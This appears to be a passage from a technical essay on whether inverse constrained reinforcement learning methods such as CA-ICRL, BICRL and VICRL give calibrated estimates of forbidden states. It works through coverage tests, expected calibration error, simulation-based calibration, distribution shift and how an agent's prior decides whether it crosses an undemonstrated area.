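If CA-ICRL inferred a constraint at 70% confidence from each of many sets of demonstrations, at least 70% of those constraints should be at least as constraining as the true one, meaning that they forbid everything it forbids. The experiments instead measured how often a policy broke the true constraint, which can be very different from this coverage rate.

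Suppose the true rule is that Half-Cheetah must not go more than 3 units behind the origin, and every training run learns a limit of 3.5. None of the learned constraints covers the true one, so coverage is 0%. But if the robot happens to turn back after 2 units, it never breaks the rule, and the violation rate is also 0%. Suppose instead that 70% of the runs learn a strict enough limit, and policies from the other 30% break the rule on one trajectory in ten. Coverage is then exactly 70%, but the violation rate is 3%, far below the 30% that the researchers would accept.

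Zhang and colleagues measured map accuracy and constraint violations separately in their maze experiments. They scored each learned map by its overlap with the true forbidden region, which is the area both mark as forbidden divided by the area either does. In the "Obstacle" maze, their method's overlap was 0.59 and its agents spent 4% of their time in forbidden areas. In the "Disk" maze, the overlap was higher, at 0.82, but so was the time in forbidden areas, at 8%. Even a planner that had the true map violated the constraint up to 6% of the time, because its controller clipped corners. Overlap, unlike the violation rate, describes the constraint instead of the agent's behaviour, but it isn't quite coverage, because a map that is too strict also scores lower.

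The quantile also falls short of the claim because CA-ICRL applies it to one trajectory at a time, while covering the true constraint requires being right about every trajectory at once. Errors compound across trajectories, as they did across the cells along a route. With 90% confidence in each of 20 trajectories, the chance that all 20 are right is 12% if the errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together. The Beta for a single trajectory contains no information about how its errors relate to those of other trajectories.

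The claim also has a problem with hard constraints, which all seven tasks have. A trajectory that breaks a hard constraint has a true feasibility of 0, but every quantile of a Beta distribution between 0% and 100% is above 0. CA-ICRL therefore overestimates the feasibility of every forbidden trajectory, whatever the confidence level. In practice this may not matter, because a feasibility of 0.01 can be low enough to keep an agent away. But that depends on the cost limit, and the method has no rule connecting the cost limit to the confidence level.

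Subramanian and colleagues list among their limitations that the policy is not guaranteed to satisfy the true constraint. This is consistent with the coverage claim, since a constraint with 90% coverage can fail in the other 10% of cases. A policy can also break a rule that the learned constraint covers if training has not taught it to respect the constraint, or if it enters one of the states that Qadri and colleagues studied, from which a crash is inevitable. However, Subramanian and colleagues don't prove the coverage claim, and their calibration-error experiment scores predictions about individual trajectories instead of coverage.

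A direct test would be fairly easy. Each robot task has a single boundary, so a researcher could give the trained network trajectories that turn back at different positions and record where it stops permitting them. Repeating this for the 50 training runs would show how many learned boundaries were on the safe side of the true one. At 70% confidence, at least 35 of them should be, give or take about three. The runs would need different sets of demonstrations, or the test would measure only the variation between random seeds.

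### Where the confidence level enters the training

The coverage claim would follow if the Beta were a correct posterior, at least for one trajectory at a time. But CA-ICRL doesn't obtain the Beta from Bayes' rule. It adjusts the network's weights to maximise

Σᵢ [R(τᵢ) + log φ*(τᵢ)] − N log Z,

which is the log of the usual maximum-entropy likelihood with the quantile φ* in place of the feasibility, including inside the normaliser Z. The objective has no term for a prior and no term that compares the stated confidence with how often the constraint is strict enough.

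The objective depends on the Beta only through φ*, so the network can offset a change in the confidence level by changing the Beta. For example, Beta(9, 3) at 70% confidence and Beta(6.33, 1) at 90% both give a feasibility of 0.695, and therefore the same likelihood. If the network is flexible enough, the feasibilities that best fit the demonstrations at 70% will also fit them best at 90%. The engineer who asked for more confidence would then get the same constraint, with a more optimistic Beta.

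The cancellation is imperfect because each comparison can add at most 1 to a count. With N demonstrations, the highest possible feasibility is (1 − ξ)^(1/(N+1)). The lowest possible cost of a trajectory with 150 demonstrations is therefore 0.2% at 30% confidence and 1.5% at 90%. With 15 demonstrations, it would be 13% at 90% confidence. This minimum could matter if the cost limit is very small, and its decline would loosen the constraint as demonstrations accumulate.

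The sweep on Walker shows that the confidence level affects behaviour. Apart from the cap on the counts, the most likely reason is that the level changes where training starts. With the same initial weights, a higher level gives lower feasibilities, and training may stop before the network has fully compensated. This explanation fits the researchers' observation that CA-ICRL is conservative from the beginning. If it is right, the amount of extra caution depends on the initial weights and the length of training, so a 90% setting may not be as safe on one task as on another.

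An engineer could get a constraint at a chosen confidence level more directly from BICRL's samples. For 90% confidence, the engineer could look for the smallest set of closures that contains all the forbidden states in at least 90% of the samples, as in the table for the courier. The result would be only as good as the prior. With a prior of 0.5, closing B and D covers the true constraint with a probability of 50%, so even 70% confidence would require closing the yard too. But the prior would at least be explicit, and the confidence level could not cancel out.

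### Deciding whether there are enough demonstrations

CA-ICRL is also meant to help an engineer decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. The engineer chooses a confidence level and a minimum reward. CA-ICRL infers a constraint at that level and trains a policy under it. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the engineer collects more demonstrations and tries again. More demonstrations should help because a small data set produces an unnecessarily strict constraint, which lowers the reward.

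Subramanian and colleagues tried this on Blocked Walker at 80% confidence, raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200. Higher targets needed more demonstrations, as expected.

The reward reported in these experiments counted only trajectories that obeyed the true constraint. An engineer who doesn't know that constraint can't exclude the trajectories that violate it. If CA-ICRL wrongly leaves shortcut B open, the agent takes B, earns more than the courier did and passes the test.

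Repeating the test raises the chance of getting a constraint that is too loose. If each round had a 10% chance of producing one and the rounds were independent, the chance of getting at least one in five rounds would be 41%. The rounds share most of their demonstrations, so the real figure would probably be lower. The procedure is still most likely to stop at a round where the constraint is too loose, because the reward is highest there.

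Checking the final constraint against held-out demonstrations would catch only an error of being too strict, which shows up when the constraint forbids a trip that an expert made. A constraint that is too loose would pass because it permits every expert trip.

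## Testing calibration in states the demonstrations never reached

A calibration test needs labelled examples of forbidden behaviour, which held-out demonstrations cannot provide. The only direct test for inverse constrained reinforcement learning seems to be in an appendix to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

Subramanian and colleagues trained CA-ICRL, at 70% confidence, and VICRL on 150 expert trajectories in each of the five robot tasks. They then simulated 500 trajectories, of which 250 obeyed the true constraint and 250 broke it, and compared each method's feasibilities with these labels. Their measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability:

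ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

The sum runs over the bins, |B_m| is the number of trajectories in bin m, and n is the total number of trajectories. For each bin, acc is the share of predictions that are correct, and conf is the average stated probability. If a bin holds 100 of the 500 trajectories, with an average stated probability of 0.9 and 80 correct predictions, it adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to the error.

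With five bins, CA-ICRL had a lower error than VICRL in four tasks and a similar error in the Biased Pendulum. Subramanian and colleagues plot the errors over training but don't provide a table of final values. They attribute CA-ICRL's lower error to its direct comparison of each trajectory with every demonstration, and VICRL's larger error to its approximate posterior.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test since. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues evaluated their maze maps on a 161 by 161 grid of positions, but they first converted every score to a yes or no.

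### What the 500 trajectories can show

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated on average by giving every input the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the answer. Half of the 500 trajectories are feasible, so a method that gave each one a feasibility of 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero, although it couldn't tell a safe run from a crash.

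Good calibration on an equal split of feasible and forbidden trajectories also doesn't carry over to other mixtures. Suppose that in the test, 80% of the trajectories rated 0.8 are feasible. If 90% of the trajectories that an agent considers in a new task are feasible, and each kind otherwise resembles its counterpart in the test, that figure rises to 97%. If only 10% are feasible, it falls to 31%. The test therefore favours a method that behaves as if half of all trajectories were forbidden, whether or not that is true where the agent will work.

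Another difficulty comes from how the test assigns labels. It calls a trajectory feasible if its stated probability of being feasible is above 0.5 and infeasible if it is below, so conf is presumably the probability of the chosen label. A feasibility of 0.1 then means 90% confidence that the trajectory is infeasible, and it goes into the same bin as a feasibility of 0.9. Suppose 100 trajectories have a feasibility of 0.9, of which 80 are feasible, and another 100 have a feasibility of 0.1, of which none are. The method is right about 180 of the 200, which matches its 90% confidence, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. But 20% of the trajectories it rated 90% likely to be feasible are infeasible, which is twice the stated risk.

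A one-sided measure would detect this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. If an engineer bins the trajectories by feasibility and counts only the bins where the stated feasibility is too high, the first hundred trajectories add 0.02 to the error, and the low ratings of the second hundred cannot offset it.

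It is also unclear whether the test scored the mean of CA-ICRL's Beta distribution or the quantile, which is meant to be too low. In the earlier example with 100 demonstrations, the mean was 0.75 and the quantile at 70% confidence was 0.695. If 75% of such trajectories are feasible, the mean is perfectly calibrated and the quantile is 0.055 too low. A very low ECE for the quantile would suggest that it wasn't adding the caution the engineer asked for.

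Finally, with 500 trajectories split into bins of 100, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would give an error of about 0.03 by chance. A small difference between CA-ICRL and VICRL would therefore be weak evidence that either is better calibrated. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, prove a bound on binned errors that includes a term for this chance error, which shrinks only as each bin gets more samples.

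### Measuring the error away from the demonstrations

Even with these problems fixed, an average over all trajectories could hide the error that matters most for a new task. Suppose the top bin contains 200 of the 500 trajectories, all with a predicted feasibility of 0.95. Of these, 150 resemble the demonstrations, and 95% of them are feasible. The other 50 enter unfamiliar states, and only half of them are feasible. About 84% of the bin is then feasible, which leaves a gap of 0.1125. The bin holds two fifths of the trajectories, so it adds only 0.045 to the ECE. The error on the unfamiliar trajectories is 0.45, ten times as large. If only 10 of the 200 were unfamiliar, the bin would add 0.009, but the error on those 10 would still be 0.45.

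Image classifiers have this problem. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 504 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how isolated each image was by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, then compared isolated and typical images with the same confidence scores. In more than 80% of the networks, accuracy differed significantly between the two groups, and the networks tended to be more overconfident about the isolated images. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, hardly helped.

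Xiong and colleagues propose a measure that bins predictions by both confidence and distance. They illustrate it with a model that gives every image a confidence of 0.7, although its accuracy is 0.9 in one region and 0.5 in the other. If the regions are equally common, the ECE is zero because the errors cancel, while their measure is 0.2. They prove that their measure is never lower than the ECE.

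Their measure fixes the cancellation, but it is still an average. In the example with 50 unfamiliar trajectories, nothing cancels, so it would give the top bin the same 0.045 as before. An engineer needs a separate figure for each region. Barbera and colleagues describe a local measure, the maximum local calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes near each test point and takes the largest mismatch.

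For constraints, distance is only a rough guide to how much the demonstrations reveal. The shortcut B could be one street away from route A or half a mile away, and three trips on A would be equally strong evidence about B. It would be better to group the undemonstrated states by q, the probability that the demonstrator would have passed through the state if it were permitted. A method could be well calibrated for states with a high q, like B, but badly calibrated for states with a q near zero, like the yard. Any error in the model of the demonstrator would carry over into this grouping, so it would be sensible to report the results by distance too.

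A single map is not enough to test calibration under either grouping. Suppose a method gives every unvisited cell a 10% chance of being forbidden, and the map has one forbidden block that covers a tenth of those cells. The overall error is zero, but the local error is 0.9 inside the block and 0.1 elsewhere. No method could have done better if the demonstrations contained no evidence about the block. To test the 10% figure, we would need many maps, and would check whether a cell in that situation is forbidden on about a tenth of them. With 200 independent maps, the observed frequency would typically fall within two percentage points of the true one. The five robot tasks have one boundary each, so they provide only five data points for this test, however many trajectories we simulate.

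### Coverage of the true constraint

Calibration in individual states does not show that the constraint is right as a whole. Checking this requires a coverage test, which repeats the inference on many sets of demonstrations and counts how often the credible set contains the true constraint.

Researchers in neighbouring fields already run such tests. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) infers unknown parameters of an optimisation problem from its solutions, which is close to inferring constraints. It generates data, repeats the inference 100 times, and counts how often a 95% region contains the true parameters. With 100 repetitions, a correct method's coverage would typically fall within about two percentage points of 95%. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses 4,096 simulated cases,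 which narrows that margin to about a third of a point, and defines perfect calibration as correct coverage at every level, not just 95%.

The test's result depends on how the researcher chooses the true constraints. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) distinguishes a credible region, which contains a given share of the posterior probability, from a confidence region, which must contain the truth at least that often whatever the truth is. In the courier example, with a prior of 0.1 and three trips on A, closing B and D covers the true constraint with a probability of 90%. This list of closures always covers the true constraint except in the tenth of towns where the yard is forbidden, where it never does. Its coverage averages 90% across all towns, but it is not a 90% confidence region because it gives an agent no protection in towns where the yard is forbidden.

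The engineer could reach 90% coverage in every kind of town only by closing the yard everywhere, as the method of Lindner and colleagues does. Researchers testing coverage should therefore report it separately for constraints the demonstrations could have revealed and for those they could not. They should also report the size of the closed area, because closing the whole map gives 100% coverage.

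### Simulation-based calibration

For a Bayesian method, there is a standard way to produce as many test cases as needed. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out a procedure that uses simulated worlds in which the truth is known. Applied to constraints, it would go like this:

1. Draw a set of forbidden states from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations that obey it, using the same model of the demonstrator as the likelihood.
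3. Run the sampler on these demonstrations.
4. Take a quantity such as the number of forbidden states, and find where its true value ranks among the sampled values.
5. Repeat many times, and check that every rank occurs about equally often.

Simulation-based calibration works because the posterior, averaged over all the data sets the model could produce, must equal the prior. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains how to interpret failures. Ranks that pile up in the middle mean the posterior is too wide, ranks that pile up at both ends mean it is too narrow, and a lopsided pattern means it is biased.

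With one yes-or-no state, most of the ranks would be ties, so comparing probabilities with frequencies is simpler. In a simulation of 1,000 towns with no detour and a prior of 0.1 that B is closed, B is closed in about 100 towns, and the courier there takes A three times in a row. B is open in the other 900, and the courier takes A three times in about 33 of those. A correct sampler gives a 75% probability that B is closed in each of the 133 towns with three trips on A, and B is closed in 75% of them. In the remaining 867 towns the courier used B at least once, so the probability that B is closed is zero. The average probability over all 1,000 towns is 10%, which matches the prior.

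This test would catch several of the faults described in earlier sections. For example, a BICRL run that is too short gives some states like the yard zero probability of being forbidden, although such states are forbidden in a tenth of the simulated towns. The test might also show the effect of VICRL counting the prior again for every recorded step. It would probably miss the trap with the two bridges, because with a prior of 0.1 per cell, all five cells of a given bridge are closed in only about one town in 100,000.

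Successive samples from a random walk resemble each other, which distorts the ranks, so *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) recommends keeping only widely spaced ones. It also warns that poor approximations can pass the test. For example, a method that ignored the demonstrations and always gave B a 10% chance of being closed would be right on average over the 1,000 towns. The same method would be exactly right for the yard, and its error on B would appear only if someone looked separately at the towns with three trips on A, where the correct figure is 75%.

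According to the 2018 paper, simulation-based calibration checks only the computation. The simulated towns come from the same prior that the sampler uses, so a correct sampler passes whether the prior is 0.1 or 0.5, even though the resulting probabilities for the yard differ by a factor of five.

The paper recommends a second check of the model's assumptions, which compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. This could reveal that the courier is less rational than the likelihood assumes, since the predicted trips would not match the real ones. It cannot test the prior for the yard, because the predicted trips are the same whether the yard is open or closed.

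A researcher can learn more by making the simulated worlds differ from the model on purpose. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) describes rank checks of this kind, in which the model that generates the data does not match the one that analyses them. For the courier, suppose the sampler always uses a prior of 0.1 but the real share of forbidden places is different. The table shows how often each place is really forbidden when the courier has taken only A:

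| Real share of forbidden places | B after 3 trips | B after 10 trips | Yard after any number of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| Sampler's answer | 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Ten trips make the prior for B almost irrelevant. The demonstrations never reach the yard, so the sampler's posterior there is right only if its prior was, and more demonstrations that avoid the yard would not reduce any error.

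### Neural networks under distribution shift

BICRL has an explicit prior to test in this way, but ensembles and dropout do not. Their behaviour in unfamiliar states has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers tested on data unlike their training data (distribution shift).

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained several kinds of network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on heavily corrupted versions. The table gives the average ECE over five training runs:

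| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble (members share most weights) | 0.032 | 0.308 |

The full ensemble was the best calibrated in both tests. But its calibration error was about 30 times as large on the corrupted images, where it averaged 20 percentage points, which is too much for most safety decisions. Its advantage over a single network also shrank, as its error went from a fifth of the single network's to about two thirds. BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing weights, behaved much like a single network because its members hardly differed.

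Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 16 networks on satellite images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss of calibration. Under the thickest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the networks stayed so confident that a rule for withholding uncertain answers withheld almost none. If a constraint network behaved like this, avoiding only the states it is unsure about would not make an agent safer.

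Adding a Gaussian process on top of the networks roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Chou and colleagues' Gaussian process was similarly too cautious about open space.

Disagreement between ensemble members is not a dependable warning either. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), the disagreement among five networks had a correlation of 0.83 with their actual error under strong shift. Under moderate or mild shift, the correlation was only 0.04, probably because the networks had all learned nearly the same function. The correlation for dropout was steadier, ranging from 0.21 to 0.45.

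*Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports that Bayesian networks, which have a distribution over their weights, tended to be better calibrated than networks with dropout, though calibration errors were significantly higher in mismatched settings. So a more careful approximation to the posterior seems to help, but not enough to remove the problem.

Less evidence comes from reinforcement learning itself. Besides the weaknesses of dropout and ensembles already described, Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that policies built from a common type of network make overconfident predictions for extreme inputs.

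The figures for images don't carry over directly to constraints, and constraint networks are probably calibrated worse than those figures suggest. A blurred photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so a better network could identify it. But if a constraint network receives only the coordinates of the yard, nothing in its input shows whether the yard is forbidden.

Conformal prediction uses a trained model's errors on held-out labelled examples to set how wide its answers must be to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a feasibility question, the answer can be "permitted", "forbidden" or "either". The coverage rate is guaranteed whatever the model. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes a version whose guarantee holds separately for feasible and infeasible points, so good results on permitted states would not hide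 bad ones on forbidden states.

The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new case to be exchangeable, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the examples. States from an old delivery route and states from a new route across town are not exchangeable. The version for infeasible points also needs labelled examples of forbidden states, which demonstrations do not contain.

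### Which states count as forbidden

All these tests require a correct label for each state. Given the work of Qadri and colleagues, the forbidden set could be either the obstacle alone or the obstacle plus every state from which a crash is inevitable.

The result of a calibration test can reverse depending on whether the true constraint set includes states where a violation has become unavoidable or only the violations themselves. Suppose a method gives each of 200 states a 95% probability of being forbidden. In 100 of them a car has hit a tree, and in the other 100 it hasn't yet but certainly will. If the true set includes both groups, all 200 states are forbidden and the calibration error is 0.05. If it includes only the collisions, half are forbidden and the error is 0.45.

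The CA-ICRL appendix labelled whole trajectories by whether they broke the true constraint. A Half-Cheetah run that ended 2.9 units behind the origin, moving backwards at full speed, would therefore count as feasible, although the robot might not have been able to stop before the limit at 3 units.

For an agent with the same vehicle as the demonstrator, the larger set is the better label, because entering any of those states leads to a violation. For a different vehicle, it would be better to recover the obstacle and then work out which states make a violation unavoidable for that vehicle. Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the obstacle by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that are forbidden in all of them. The constraints learned from a fast car and a slow lorry would both include a tree, but would differ over the space in front of it.

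Their proof also depends on how much of the map the demonstrator covers. It starts with an agent that knows no constraints and moves randomly enough to reach every state sooner or later. The best classifier for telling this agent from the expert scores each state by

log(how often the agent visits it / how often the expert visits it).

The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state eventually, the infinite scores mark exactly the states where a crash has happened or is inevitable. With a limited set of recordings, they also mark every safe state the expert happened to miss, including the yard.

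Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such complete coverage is hard to guarantee. They attribute the errors in their experiment to the limit of about 200 start and goal pairs. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai warn that the learned constraint can wrongly exclude safe states that the demonstrations do not reach. Their method uses this constraint to label data for a second network, which would then learn the same mistake.

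The scores these networks produce are not probabilities either. Qadri and colleagues restrict the output to between −1 and 1, and treat a score above 0.6 as a sign that a state is probably unsafe. Yang and Sibai use cutoffs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in different tasks. Converting such scores into calibrated probabilities would require fitting the conversion on labelled states, and the undemonstrated states have no labels.

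### Deciding whether to cross the yard

Suppose an agent gains 5 units of reward by crossing the yard but loses 100 if the yard is forbidden. If p is the probability that the yard is forbidden, the expected gain is 5 − 100p, so crossing is worthwhile only if p is below 5%.

Suppose two engineers start with different priors that the shortcut, B, is forbidden, one 10% and the other 1%. Three demonstrated trips on A raise these probabilities to about 75% and 21%. Since both are far above 5%, with the same stakes each engineer would keep the agent off B.

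Two agents with the same recordings can disagree about crossing the yard, even with perfect samplers, because the probability of a constraint there remains equal to each agent's prior. With a prior of 10%, crossing has an expected loss of 5 and the agent goes around, while with a prior of 1%, it has an expected gain of 4 and the agent drives through.

An ordinary benchmark would hardly help anyone choose between these priors. If states like the yard made up 2% of the test, the difference between 10% and 1% could change the ECE by at most 0.0018, far less than the noise from 500 trajectories.

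Records of other yards would be more useful. If the engineer checks a random sample of comparable yards and all of them are permitted, a sample of 59 is enough to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of comparable yards are forbidden, and a sample of 299 is enough to establish that fewer than 1% are. Deciding which yards are comparable is the hard part, because the feature that leads the agent to favor crossing this yard, such as a gate that is normally locked, may also make the yard unusual.

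The threshold applies to the whole crossing, so the choice of grid can reverse the decision. If each cell independently has a 1% prior probability of being forbidden, the chance of meeting a forbidden cell is 4.9% when the grid divides the path across the yard into five cells and 5.9% when it divides the path into six.

The agent could also request a demonstration, as the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does. It could ask the courier to make a delivery just beyond the yard. If the courier would never break a ban, a trip through the yard would prove that crossing it is permitted, and a long detour would be evidence that it isn't.

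The value of the answer also depends on the prior. If a demonstration would reveal the yard's status for certain, an agent with a prior of 10% should give up to 4.5 units of reward for it, because it would otherwise go around and gain nothing. An agent with a prior of 1% should give up at most 0.95. If requesting a demonstration reduces reward by 2 units, the first agent asks and the second drives in, so a prior that is too low also makes the agent less likely to discover the mistake before it matters.
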